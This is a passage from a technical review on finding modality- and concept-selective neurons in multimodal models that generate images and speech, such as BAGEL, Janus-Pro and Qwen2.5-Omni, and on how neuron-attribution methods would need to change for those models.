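*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) examines Topo-Omni, a model whose units are arranged on a sheet modelled on the brain's cortex. The researchers look for regions that respond to faces, bodies, scenes, objects or words. To test a region, they add or subtract a category's typical activation pattern in the top 10% of units for that category. Because the categories are visual ones and words, the design extends the search for concept neurons rather than modality neurons. The layout could also help researchers compare models. An ordinary neuron's index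 has no meaning, but if separately trained versions of Topo-Omni developed a face region in a similar place, researchers could compare those regions without matching individual units.

### Questions asked aloud and videos with sound

The tests of facial emotion used written questions, and a model may use the same picture differently when the question is spoken. *Investigating and Enhancing Vision-Audio Capability in Omnimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that question tokens attend less to image tokens when the question is spoken. Attention to the image was high in the early layers for both kinds of question, so the paper suggests that the models may fail to combine sound and vision well in later layers. A mask that works for written questions about faces should therefore be tested again with spoken ones.

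Video also raises the problem that the picture and the sound can conflict. Researchers could use the masks from the study of voices and faces to test such conflicts at the neuron level. They could show a model clips in which a person smiles while speaking angrily, and switch off the anger neurons selected from voices. If those neurons mainly process the voice, the model should answer "happy" more often. If they mainly promote the answer "anger", switching them off should have a similar effect on clips with an angry face and a cheerful voice.

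## What changes when the model also generates images and sound?

In the studies so far, researchers judged every model by its text output. When a model outputs pictures or speech, several assumptions behind the localisation methods fail, and each needs a different fix. Two open models illustrate most of these problems. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro generates a picture as a sequence of codes, while ByteDance's BAGEL starts from random noise and removes it over many steps.

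### "Image token" has several meanings

MINER assumes that each token has one modality and that each modality has one kind of token. Janus-Pro (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't fit the second assumption, because it has two kinds of image token. When it answers a question about a picture, it uses features from the SigLIP encoder that describe the picture's content. When it generates a picture, it uses codes from a codebook of 16,384 entries. Each code covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a 384 × 384 picture takes 576 codes. Both kinds of token pass through the same transformer, so a neuron that responds strongly to "image tokens" might respond to the features, the codes or both.

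BAGEL, presented in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), combines a semantic encoder (ViT) with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE compresses a picture into a grid of numbers called latents and can rebuild the picture from them.

| Token in BAGEL | What it contains | When it occurs | Weights that process it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a word or word fragment | prompts and answers | understanding expert |
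| ViT | semantic features of a finished picture | questions about pictures, editing | understanding expert |
| Clean VAE | latents of a finished picture | when a picture guides later output, as in editing | generation expert |
| Noised VAE | latents mixed with noise | while BAGEL generates a picture | generation expert |

These differences affect what a model can do with a token. Ye and colleagues tested this in MODUS, their extension of BAGEL, by having it estimate depth from a picture. The error was 15.1 with ViT features alone, 6.9 with VAE latents alone and 6.5 with both. With only ViT features, a chair was still recognizable but had the wrong shape. The model depicted a black display panel as a cavity when it had only VAE latents. A search that pools all image tokens would therefore mix neurons that respond to what an object is with neurons that respond to its exact geometry.

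MODUS encodes photographs, depth maps, surface normals, edge maps and segmentation maps with the same VAE and ViT, so researchers can't tell a token's modality from its format. They have to take the label from the request or the dataset.

MINER needs another change before it can be used to study generation, because Huang and colleagues sort only the prompt's tokens. The prompt "draw a red bus" contains text and special markers but no image tokens, so the method would return no image neurons. It would also have to score the generated tokens and keep them separate from the tokens of input pictures.

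In a model that generates codes one after another, the activations at each code's position help to choose the next code. The model chooses the first code at the marker that opens the image, which MINER would class as "special". Each position therefore needs two labels, one for what it contains and one for what the model predicts there.

Generation also casts doubt on the idea that most information stays among tokens of the same type. *AIA* (2025) measured how much attention image tokens pay to text while a model generates a picture. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the share was around 40% through most of the layers and fell sharply in the last ones. That share is hard to dismiss as minor, and it means a neuron active at an image token might be responding to a word in the prompt. Researchers could check by changing one word, keeping the starting noise the same, and seeing which activations at the image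 tokens change.

### Outputs without words

Pan and colleagues' contribution score and HONES both multiply a neuron's output direction by a word's row in the unembedding matrix. This still works for text answers in an any-to-any model, but whether it works for pictures depends on how the model produces them.

Emu3's unembedding matrix has a row for each image code, as it does for each word. Janus-Pro has a separate prediction head for image codes, so a researcher would have to use that head instead of the unembedding matrix. If the head is a single matrix, each neuron still adds its own term to each code's score. If it contains a nonlinear layer, the score is no longer a sum of one term per neuron, and the researcher would have to estimate a neuron's effect with gradients or by deactivating it.

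Either way, the result is a list of code numbers, and no code stands for a dog. The same code may be useful for fur, carpet and dry grass. One repair is to compare groups of codes. A researcher could generate many pictures of dogs, find the squares that show a dog, and average the rows of the codes chosen there:

u_dog = average row for codes in dog squares − average row for codes in other squares

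The score would then be hₙ(i) × (u_dog · dₙ), where i is now the position that predicts the square. The score would need its own causal test, because u_dog could represent brown textures instead of dogs.

BAGEL has no list of possible outputs for its pictures. It uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching, in which training mixes the clean latent x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

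Here t is 0 for a clean latent and 1 for pure noise. The model learns to predict the velocity, ε − x₀, which is the direction from the clean latent to the noise. To generate a picture, it starts with noise and repeatedly takes small steps against the predicted velocity. Suppose one entry of the latent is 2 and the matching noise entry is −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct velocity is −3. Moving against that velocity from t = 0.5 to t = 0 adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which recovers the original 2.

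Each noised token in BAGEL stands for a 2 × 2 block of latents with 16 channels, so the velocity at that token has 64 numbers. If a matrix W_v maps the residual stream to the velocity and we ignore normalisation, a neuron's direct contribution is the vector hₙ(i) W_v dₙ. No row of W_v corresponds to a word such as "dog", so the original score has no equivalent here.

A replacement could compare two prompts. Starting from the same noisy latents, the researcher would record the velocity for "a dog on a beach" and for "a cat on a beach", then measure how far each neuron pushes towards the difference:

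s(n) = Σᵢ hₙ(i) × (W_v dₙ) · (v_dog(i) − v_cat(i))

The sum runs over the image tokens. Because dogs and cats have different shapes, neurons related to outlines and backgrounds would score highly, as would neurons related to the animals. Several pairs of prompts would help separate the two groups.

Each speech code covers a fraction of a second and, as with image codes, no single code stands for a concept such as "angry". With speech, researchers must also determine whether a neuron affects the wording or the voice. If deactivating a neuron in Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker makes the reply sound calmer, the model may just have chosen calmer words. Researchers could separate the two effects by forcing the Thinker to keep its original text and listening for any change that remains.

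### When should researchers measure and mask a neuron?

A one-word answer depends on one pass through the model, whereas Janus-Pro needs a new prediction for each of the 576 codes that make up a picture. Other models revise the whole picture many times. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edited activations in two such models, which fill in masked codes. The edit acted 32 times per picture in Lumina-DiMOO and 260 times in Omni-Diffusion, because both models run all their layers again at each step.

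BAGEL is different again. It processes the prompt and any input pictures first and stores the resulting attention keys and values, then updates the noised tokens at every step. A neuron in the understanding expert therefore has one activation per prompt token, whereas a neuron in the generation expert has a new one for every noised token at every step. The notation hₙ(i) is too short for this. A fuller version is:

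hₙ(i, t, g)

Here t is the step and g identifies the guidance pass, explained below.

Averaging activations over all generation steps could hide neurons that determine what kind of picture the model makes. Suppose generation takes 50 steps. Neuron C has an activation of 5 in the first two steps and 0 afterwards, while neuron D has an activation of 0.3 throughout. Their means are 0.2 and 0.3, so D ranks higher even if C determines whether the output is a photograph or a depth map.

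MODUS gives some reason to expect neurons like C, because Ye and colleagues found that its early steps usually settle the target modality and later ones mainly refine it. When they trained it with few examples from the noisiest steps, it often confused modalities, for example by producing surface normals when asked for depth. Its depth error was 21.9, compared with 8.4 when training covered all steps evenly. Ye and colleagues' project page compares runs with 1 to 50 steps, and the evenly trained model produces the right modality even in a single step. These results describe the whole model rather than individual neurons, but they suggest reporting neuron scores separately for early, middle and late steps.

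*Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) offers a way to check how much the step matters for individual neurons. It examined the generation component of unified models over many prompts and steps, and classed neurons as active if their scores were consistently in the top half and inactive if their scores never were. The scores of the remaining neurons depend on the prompt or the step, so a single measurement is most likely to be misleading for them.

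The timing of a mask also matters, because a change at one step alters the picture that every later step receives. If a researcher masks a neuron from the start and the final picture lacks a dog, the neuron may have mattered only in the first step. To test step 10 alone, the researcher can save the unmasked model's unfinished picture at that point, restart from it, and mask the neuron for that step only. In Janus-Pro, the researcher can instead feed the model the codes from its unmasked run and measure how the mask changes the probability of the next code. Masked and unmasked runs should also start with the same noise, because different noise produces different pictures even with the same prompt and no mask.

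Guidance adds a further choice. Many image generators make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

v = v_without + w (v_with − v_without)

The weight w is usually greater than 1. To prepare BAGEL for this, Deng and colleagues randomly dropped text, ViT or clean VAE tokens during training, so the model can also predict without them.

If a neuron contributes the same amount c to both predictions and w is 4, deactivating it in both passes changes v by −c. Deactivating it only in the pass with the prompt changes v by −4c, which makes the neuron look four times as important. A neuron that contributes c only when the prompt is present changes v by −4c with either mask. Masking both passes is the better default because it is equivalent to removing the neuron from the model. Comparing the activations from the two passes would then show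 which neurons respond to the prompt.

### Specificity that the architecture builds in

BAGEL's generation expert is a second, complete set of transformer weights. Deng and colleagues made it by duplicating the Qwen2.5 language model, then sent all VAE tokens through the copy and all text and ViT tokens through the original. They compared this design with two alternatives in smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter models. Duplicating only the feed-forward layers and sharing all the weights both gave a higher training loss, especially for image generation. All three designs used the same computation per token.

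The fixed routing makes some neurons look perfectly specific to one type of token. Suppose a researcher applies LAPE to BAGEL with text tokens and noised VAE tokens as the two categories. A neuron in the generation expert never receives text, so its firing probability for text is 0/0. If the software records this as zero, all of the neuron's activity belongs to one category and its entropy is 0, which indicates maximum specificity. Every neuron in that expert that ever fires would get this score, even before training.

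Comparing tokens is informative only when they could have reached the same neuron. In BAGEL's understanding expert, text tokens can be compared with ViT tokens. In its generation expert, clean VAE tokens can be compared with noised ones, or noised tokens from one prompt with those from another.

MODUS allows more such comparisons because its 1D expert generates eight modalities and its 2D expert seven. The 1D expert works one token at a time, with a separate tokenizer for each modality, while the 2D expert uses flow matching. Tokens within a 2D modality attend to each other in both directions, but across modalities they attend only to earlier tokens. Depth maps and edge maps use the same weights in the 2D expert, so a neuron that mattered only for depth would have become specialised during training. Captions come from the 1D expert, so a difference between caption neurons and depth neurons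 could come from the routing alone.

Because BAGEL's generation expert began as a copy of its understanding expert, each neuron in one has a counterpart at the same layer and index in the other. Training on trillions of tokens may have given paired neurons different functions, but a researcher could still select neurons for "dog" in one expert and test their counterparts in the other.

### What expert routing shows

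Mixture-of-experts layers raise a similar problem, except that the router usually learns where to send each token. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, describes designs ranging from fixed partitions between modalities to routers with no modality rule. *MoST* (2026), a speech and text model, has a fixed partition, with one group of experts for text and another for audio, so finding "audio experts" in it would only confirm how its developers built it.

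*Unveiling Multimodal Processing* (Wu, Su et al., 2025) converts multimodal models that had no experts into mixtures of many small experts, then maps how often text, images and audio activate each one. It classes some experts as modality-specific and others as shared, and suggests that the most active shared experts handle basic logic while less active ones hold knowledge of particular domains. Models pruned using these patterns performed much better than models with random experts removed, and sometimes matched or beat the original model. This supports the claim that the less active experts are dispensable, but it doesn't establish that a "modality-specific" expert serves only one modality, which would require a separate test for each modality.

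In models trained with a router from the start, experts can specialise strongly by modality. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) measured the text share of each expert's activations in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The experts formed two clusters. Text accounted for at most 5% of activations in 462 experts and for 60% to 65% in another 433. The text-leaning experts still handled many image tokens, so they were less specialised than the experts that handled little text.

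Other models have a different balance. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) found more image-leaning than text-leaning experts in Qwen3-VL, but the reverse in Gemma-4 (292 to 521). Even in Qwen3-VL, the image-leaning experts received only 24.8% of the choices made for image tokens. The router favoured these experts for image tokens whether the image was a photograph or text art rendered as a picture, which suggests that routing depends more on format than on content. Because a model may not need the experts it chooses often, the study also disables experts, in some tests only at image positions or only at text positions.

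Vision and audio language models output only text. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) added image generation to a mixture-of-experts model and found strong routing preferences in the first and last layers, with more sharing in the middle layers. Huang and colleagues found few modality-specific neurons in the last layers of their text-output models. This difference is consistent with the idea that a model needs specialised late layers to produce images, but the comparison is between routing in one model and neurons in others.

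Routing preferences can also make a neuron look selective when it is not. Over all tokens of modality m, the probability that neuron n fires is:

P(n fires | m) = P(router chooses n's expert | m) × P(n fires | m, expert chosen)

Suppose the router sends 20% of image tokens and 2% of text tokens to an expert, and a neuron in that expert fires on half the tokens it receives, whether image or text. The neuron then fires on 10% of all image tokens and 1% of all text tokens. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the router, although it could be mistaken for the neuron's own selectivity. Researchers should therefore report the routing rate separately from the neuron's firing rate on routed tokens. When they mask random neurons as a control, they should choose them from the same experts as the neurons being tested.

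### How MINER would work on BAGEL

Adapting MINER to BAGEL requires decisions at every stage, starting with the number of neurons. Qiu and colleagues report that BAGEL has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 18,944 neurons in each feed-forward layer.

Qiu and colleagues report that their adapters have 80.74 million parameters, which is consistent with that width. An adapter of rank 32 adds 32 × (inputs + outputs) parameters to each weight matrix. With a width of 18,944, and 512 outputs each for attention keys and values, adapters on all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers have a total of 80,740,352 parameters.

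The number of neurons is then:

28 × 18,944 = 530,432 in each expert

2 × 530,432 = 1,060,864 in both

A "2% mask" could mean about 10,600 neurons in one expert or about 21,200 across both. If a researcher pools both experts' neurons and one expert has larger activations, nearly all of the 21,200 could come from that expert. It would then lose about 4% of its neurons, close to the 5% at which Huang and colleagues saw performance nearly collapse in Qwen2-VL. Selecting 2% separately in each expert avoids this.

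The first stage needs five groups of tokens: text, special, ViT, clean VAE and noised VAE. The researcher should also divide the noised tokens by step, for instance into early, middle and late thirds. In an editing request, an input picture can appear as both ViT tokens and clean VAE tokens, which should keep separate labels.

The second stage calculates the scores. BAGEL has gated layers, so the researcher should record the whole gated product, which the contribution scores also use. The researcher can leave out the two attention-weighted scores at first, because they behaved almost like the plain mean in Qwen2-VL.

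Storing every activation becomes a problem. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image has 4,096 noised tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. Over 50 steps, each neuron in the generation expert has 204,800 activations, and the whole expert has about 109 billion, before guidance doubles the number. Instead of saving them all, the researcher can keep a running sum, maximum and count of positive values for each neuron in each group, which is enough to compute MINER's mean, maximum and probability scores.

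The software must also record the right activations. Qiu and colleagues measured how many weights understanding and generation share. They found that a list of the modules that ran was unreliable, because a model can compute a module's output and then discard it, so they had to combine the list with a record of which weights received gradients. By that measure, the two tasks share 50% of the backbone's weights in BAGEL and 87.3% in Janus-Pro.

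The third stage corrects MINER's bias towards text by dividing each total by the number of prompts that contain the relevant group. The fourth stage selects neurons separately for each expert and group, and for each third of the denoising steps. The number of neurons selected can still vary between layers.

The causal test also needs care. Answering a question about a picture runs only the understanding expert, while generating a picture runs both.

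| Task | Mask in the understanding expert | Mask in the generation expert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a picture | tests whether the selected neurons matter | cannot have any effect |
| Generate a picture from text | may harm the picture by disrupting the prompt | tests whether the selected neurons matter |
| Edit a picture | may disrupt the instruction or the semantic view of the original | may disrupt the original's details or the new picture |

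Masking any random set of neurons in the generation expert would leave answers unchanged, so finding that a mask there harms pictures but not answers doesn't show that the masked neurons are specific to image generation. To test for that, the selected neurons need to be compared with random ones from the same expert, with the same number masked in each layer and the same steps and guidance passes. Masking the selected neurons would have to harm pictures more.

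To show that the selected neurons are specialized as well as important, the researcher would need to compare effects within the expert. For example, masking neurons selected from pictures of dogs should affect generated dogs more than generated buses, or masking neurons selected from early steps should affect layout more than texture. Janus-Pro would be simpler to test in one respect, because all its tokens use the same feed-forward neurons. Masking neurons selected from the image codes it generates could also affect its answers about pictures, so finding no such effect would be some evidence that those neurons are specific to generation.

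### Which methods still work?

The table rates each method for finding neurons that affect a generated picture or voice. "Usable" means the method works on the generated tokens unchanged, "repair" means it is usable with changes such as those described above, and "undefined" means the formula refers to something the model doesn't have. The ratings are original inferences from the formulas and the model designs, not published test results, and they don't cover how to grade the output.

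| Method | External generator (NExT-GPT) | Attached speech generator (Qwen2.5-Omni) | Codes one at a time (Emu3, Janus-Pro) | Codes filled in over several passes (Dynin-Omni) | Separate weights, continuous latents (BAGEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency (LAPE, DAPE, ConAct) | repair: search the generator and choose steps | usable, if the search includes the speech generator | usable | repair: choose passes | repair within an expert; undefined between experts |
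| MINER | repair: search the generator and choose steps | repair: score generated speech tokens | repair: score generated codes | repair: score generated codes and choose passes | repair: select within each expert and choose steps |
| Pan and colleagues' contribution score | undefined | repair: score groups of speech codes | repair: score groups of image codes | repair: score groups of codes and choose passes | undefined |
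| HONES | undefined | repair: use reference speech codes | repair: use reference image codes | repair: use reference codes and choose passes | undefined |
| Deactivation with random masks | repair: choose steps and guidance passes | usable | usable | repair: choose passes | repair: match the expert, steps and guidance passes |

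## Have neurons that drive generated images or speech been found?

Researchers have found neurons that influence generated speech, and they have weaker evidence of neurons that influence generated images. In both cases the neurons are in a language-model backbone that passes its results to a separate generator. No published study seems to have located neurons for a particular object or emotion in a model that generates images within its backbone, such as Emu3, Janus-Pro or BAGEL.

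### Tracing a generated picture back to neurons

The closest test on images is in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called NAM and tried it on GILL and NExT-GPT. In both models, a language model guides external diffusion models. NExT-GPT's developers call it any-to-any. Newer designs have superseded both models.

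A generated picture of a dog usually contains other things, such as a lawn, so a search for "dog" neurons that used the whole picture would also pick up neurons for grass. NAM avoids this in three steps:

1. A segmentation model, EVA02, marks the pixels that show the dog.
2. A tool called Diffuser-Interpreter uses gradients to estimate how strongly each entry of the backbone's last hidden vector affects those pixels. Rescaling the estimates to between 0 and 1 gives a list of weights, r.
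3. NAM divides the last hidden vector among the neurons that contributed to it.

The third step is possible because the last hidden vector is a sum. Writing z for this vector, hₙ for a neuron's activation and dₙ for its output direction:

z = Σₙ hₙ dₙ + token embedding + attention terms

The direct score of a neuron is then:

s(n) = hₙ × (dₙ · r)

This is Pan and colleagues' contribution score, with r replacing a word's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose z has two entries and r is (0.9, 0.1). A neuron with an activation of 2 scores 1.8 if its direction is (1, 0) and 0.2 if its direction is (0, 1).

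The weights in r are never negative, so they show which entries matter but not whether generating a dog requires high or low values. A neuron with direction (−1, 0) would score −1.8 even if lowering the first entry made the picture more dog-like.

Like Pan and colleagues' score, the direct score ignores effects through later layers. To allow for these without computing more gradients, Fang and colleagues added a second term based on activation alone:

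S(n) = max( exp(s(n)) / Σₘ exp(s(m)), exp(hₙ) / Σₘ exp(hₘ) )

Both sums run over all neurons. The second term doesn't involve r, so a neuron can rank high without any measured connection to the dog. For example, suppose neuron A has a direct score of 2 and an activation of 1, neuron B has a direct score of 0.5 and an activation of 4, and a third neuron has 0 for both. A's final score is 0.74 and B's is 0.94, so B ranks first even though its direct score is a quarter of A's.

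NAM scores words in a similar way, starting from Pan and colleagues' formula. It keeps each neuron's contribution only for the word it contributes to most and sets the rest to zero. For each concept, NAM produces a list of "T-neurons" for the word and a list of "I-neurons" for the picture. These lists separate neurons by output, whereas Fu and colleagues separated them by whether text or an image had triggered the answer.

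### Are word neurons and picture neurons different?

Fang and colleagues gave GILL 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures, and asked it to generate a similar image for each. Both kinds of neuron were mostly in the middle and late layers of the backbone. The two sets overlapped only partly, so they conclude that the critical neurons differ by modality even for the same concept.

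The conclusion that word and picture neurons differ needs evidence that a word list and a picture list overlap less than two picture lists do, because lists normally vary. When GILL described and drew the same concept ten times, NAM's selections were more consistent than those of other methods, by 16.83% on average, but fewer than half of the neurons recurred in all ten runs. Agreement across ten lists is a stricter test than overlap between two, so this result can't be compared directly with the overlap between a word list and a picture list.

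The distinction is also unclear in the paper's own examples. In two of the six it prints, the same neuron comes first on both lists (neuron 5318 in layer 23 for "horse", and neuron 3913 in layer 25 for a picture of a bicycle). For "dog", NAM's top picture neuron is neuron 12845 in layer 24, but ranking by plain activation puts it first for the *word* "dog". Its output direction favours the words "dogs", "dog", "Dog" and "canine".

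NAM's advantage over plain activation is small. Fang and colleagues represented each selected neuron by the words most strongly associated with it, then measured how well those words matched the pictures and captions. For GILL's picture neurons, NAM scored 0.613 for similarity to the generated image, compared with 0.580 for plain activation and 0.601 for activation combined with the word's unembedding row. NAM beat plain activation on all five measures, but on four of them the difference was smaller than the reported spread of the scores.

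Gradient-based and causal methods scored much lower. The causal baseline was weak, though, because it disturbed many neurons at once and divided the resulting change equally among them, so it could not distinguish an important neuron from the others in its group.

The paper reports only this comparison with words for NExT-GPT. NAM's picture neurons scored 0.585 for similarity to the generated image, and the best alternative scored 0.583. The results on depth, overlap and editing all come from GILL.

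Comparing words is also an indirect way to evaluate a picture neuron, since it measures which words the neuron would promote, not how it affects a picture. The paper does not report a direct test, such as switching off the "dog" neurons, counting how many generated pictures still contain a dog, and then repeating this with random neurons.

### What the picture edits show

The closest the paper comes to a causal test is editing. To turn a dog into a cat, Fang and colleagues changed the output directions of the selected neurons. They looked for changes Δₙ that would move the last hidden vector from its value for a dog to its value for a cat:

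Σₙ hₙ Δₙ ≈ z_cat − z_dog

A penalty kept the changes small. The researchers made similar edits using neurons chosen by six other methods and compared how large the changes had to be.

| Edit | NAM | Best alternative | Mean of the six alternatives | NAM's saving against the best / the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy to girl | 0.350 | 0.362 | 0.513 | 3.3% / 31.7% |
| Dog to cat | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.411 | 1.5% / 38.0% |
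| Cantaloupe to apple | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.377 | 2.5% / 16.2% |

The paper's text gives savings of 40.2% compared with the average alternative and nearly 15% compared with the best one, both larger than the table shows for any of the three edits.

A smaller change also need not mean that a method has found the right neurons. If D is the length of the required shift, z_cat − z_dog, and the penalty is on the total size of the changes, the smallest set of changes that produces the shift has size:

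D / √(Σₙ hₙ²)

The change needed depends on how active the neurons are, not on what they respond to. For a shift of length 6, two neurons with activations of 3 and 4 need a total change of 6 / 5 = 1.2, while two with activations of 0.3 and 0.4 need ten times as much. Any method that selects highly active neurons should therefore do well, and in all three edits the three methods that use activations without gradients needed the smallest changes.

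Almost any active neurons can produce the shift if the researcher can choose new output directions for them. Successful edits therefore show only that the last hidden vector controls the object in the picture, as it does by design in GILL. To show that the selected neurons were special, editing them would have to work better than making the same edits to random neurons with equally large activations.

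### Would the method work for sound and video?

NAM suits GILL because everything the backbone contributes to the picture passes through its last hidden vector. The diffusion steps all come after that vector, so each neuron has one activation to score instead of one per step. BAGEL's backbone takes part in every denoising step, and Emu3's produces a new hidden vector for each image code, so neither has a single vector to divide up. NAM searches only the backbone, so it leaves out the neurons inside the diffusion model.

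Fang and colleagues say the method can transfer to any other modality, such as audio or video, if segmentation and attribution tools exist for that modality. They did not try this, although NExT-GPT can generate sound.

The last step should transfer to any generator that a backbone controls through a hidden vector, because dividing that vector among neurons doesn't depend on what the generator produces. Segmentation is harder to transfer. A tool could mark a moving dog in every frame of a video, but a bark and the rain behind it can occupy the same moments and frequencies in a recording. Emotion is harder still, because anger runs through the whole voice rather than a region that a tool could mark.

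The method for attributing outputs to neurons depends on the generator. With a diffusion model for sound, one could compute gradients through the denoising steps, as with pictures. Qwen2.5-Omni's speech generator instead picks discrete codes one after another, and ordinary gradients cannot pass through those choices. A researcher could hold the codes fixed and measure how the hidden vectors affect each code's probability. The claim is therefore plausible for distinct objects and sounds in models like NExT-GPT, but finding neurons for a tone of voice with NAM would require more than new tools.

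### Emotion neurons in generated speech

Researchers can find emotion neurons by comparing a model's activations while it produces speech with different emotions, without tracing the sound backwards. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* for emotional voice conversion, in which a model repeats a recording's words with a different emotion. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio to make neutral speech sound happy, angry, sad or surprised.

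They selected neurons using only successful conversions. A conversion counted as successful if an emotion classifier recognised the requested emotion and the word error rate was at most 15%. This rate is the number of added, missing and changed words divided by the number of words in the original. They kept up to 50 successful conversions per emotion, recorded the gate activations in the backbone, and used ConAct to choose the top 0.5% of neurons.

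They then doubled the selected gates while the models converted new recordings. The classifier emotion2vec and the larger language model Qwen3-Omni each judged whether the speech had the requested emotion. The table gives the change in percentage points according to each. "Other emotion" means the mask came from a different emotion than the one requested.

| Model | Random mask (emotion2vec / Qwen3) | Mask for the requested emotion | Mask for another emotion | Change in word error rate |
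|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.52 / +0.01 | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.76 / −0.12 | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | +1.92 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.05 / +0.14 | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 0.00 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, both judges found a clear gain that depended on using the neurons for the right emotion. Kimi-Audio also gained, but the two judges differed widely on how much. MiniCPM-o hardly changed. According to the paper's abstract, all three models showed emotion-specific gains, which somewhat overstates the result for MiniCPM-o.

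When Zhao and colleagues set the selected gates in Qwen2.5-Omni to zero, the effect reversed and the model expressed the requested emotion less often. This result and the random and mismatched masks make the study a more convincing causal test than NAM's edits.

The models were poor at the task to begin with, which limits how much the selection can show. Emotion2vec classified only 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts at angry speech as angry. If that classifier also did the filtering, the 1,200 recordings set aside for selection would yield only one or two angry examples at that rate, far short of 50. Zhao and colleagues found that masks from ten examples per emotion were already noisy. The judges' results also differed for the unmodified speech. Emotion2vec classified 45.40% of the attempts at happiness as happy, while Qwen3-Omni classified 10.13% as happy.

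### Do the neurons change the voice or the words?

Stronger steering made the speech more emotional but also changed what the model said. The next table shows this for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose word error rate was 19.00% without steering.

| Factor applied to the gates | Gain in requested emotion (emotion2vec / Qwen3) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.78 / +0.37 | 19.33% |
| 1.5 | +2.00 / +1.13 | 20.67% |
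| 2 | +4.27 / +3.60 | 29.65% |
| 3 | +8.89 / +20.67 | 203.65% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. At the highest setting, the model said the wrong words instead of repeating the sentence, but its speech remained fluent. An automatic measure of naturalness fell only from 4.00 to 3.91.

Some of the emotional gain may therefore come from the wording. Qwen3-Omni can use what a speaker says, while emotion2vec relies mainly on the sound, and Qwen3-Omni's gain rose most steeply as the words changed. Counting only the outputs that kept the original sentence would help separate the two effects.

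The word error rate comes from the text that the model generates alongside its speech, not from a transcript of the audio, so it can't detect cases where the text is correct but the spoken words differ.

In a listening test, twenty people compared 100 pairs of recordings from Qwen2.5-Omni, one unsteered and one steered by doubling the gates. They judged the steered version closer to the requested emotion 62% of the time and the unsteered one 27% of the time, and were undecided for the rest. They did not hear speech steered with random neurons, so the test alone can't rule out that other disturbances would also make speech sound more emotional.

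For speakers whose voices had not been used for selection, the effect stayed strong for anger and positive for surprise, weakened for sadness, and almost disappeared for happiness.

### Where the speech neurons are

In all three models, most of the selected neurons were in the middle and late layers of the backbone. In Qwen2.5-Omni they clustered in layers 11 to 15 of 28, while in Kimi-Audio they were most common in layers 19 to 22 of 28.

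Zhao and colleagues then repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech-synthesis module. Doubling the neurons selected there changed the score for the requested emotion by +0.12 points when measured with emotion2vec and −0.42 when measured with Qwen3-Omni, no better than random neurons. The word error rate barely changed.

This suggests that the backbone largely determines the emotion and the synthesis module expresses it in speech. The module may still have emotion neurons. Scores based on how often a gate is positive may identify them poorly, or emotion may be spread over more than 0.5% of the module's neurons. So far, the neurons known to affect generated speech are in the backbone, which also generates text.

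As with other masks, more than one set of neurons can work. When human listeners instead of a classifier chose the successful conversions, the new masks shared few neurons with the old ones (average Jaccard index 0.118). But the neurons were at similar depths, and the new masks still raised the requested emotion by about three points while increasing word errors half as much as the old ones.

Other research on generated speech mostly controls larger units than single neurons. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* describes vectors that change emotion and accent in speech, and tempo and timbre in music. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) works with features instead of neurons. The model it studies, CosyVoice3, has a language-model backbone in which text and generated speech tokens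 share one residual stream, much as text and image codes do in Emu3.

Their autoencoder found features for individual speech sounds, laughter and the speaker's gender. Steering features raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79 and changed the perceived gender of the voice. It could also control the speed of speech without changing the words. Features that control the output can therefore be found even when text and speech share one stream, though this doesn't show that individual neurons can be.

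### Neurons in stand-alone image generators

More neuron-level work exists on image generators that are not part of a multimodal language model. Much of it aims at concept erasure, stopping a model from drawing something such as a protected character or a nude. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods. ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All compare how much individual feed-forward weights contribute with and without the concept in the prompt, then remove the weights that stand out. NeurErase finds neurons in the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, and switches them off during the early denoising steps.

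A researcher could use NAM to search GILL's backbone and ConceptPrune to search its diffusion model, which NAM leaves out, then compare how much disabling each set of neurons degrades generated images of dogs. NeurErase masks neurons at particular steps, which a test on BAGEL would also have to do.

Selecting the most responsive neurons is no more reliable in these models than in language models. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that many of the same attention neurons were selected for different prompts, which suggests that those neurons support image generation in general. The method therefore needs a further step to separate them from neurons for a particular concept. Without this step, masking the neurons selected for "dog" might degrade the whole image instead of removing only the dog.

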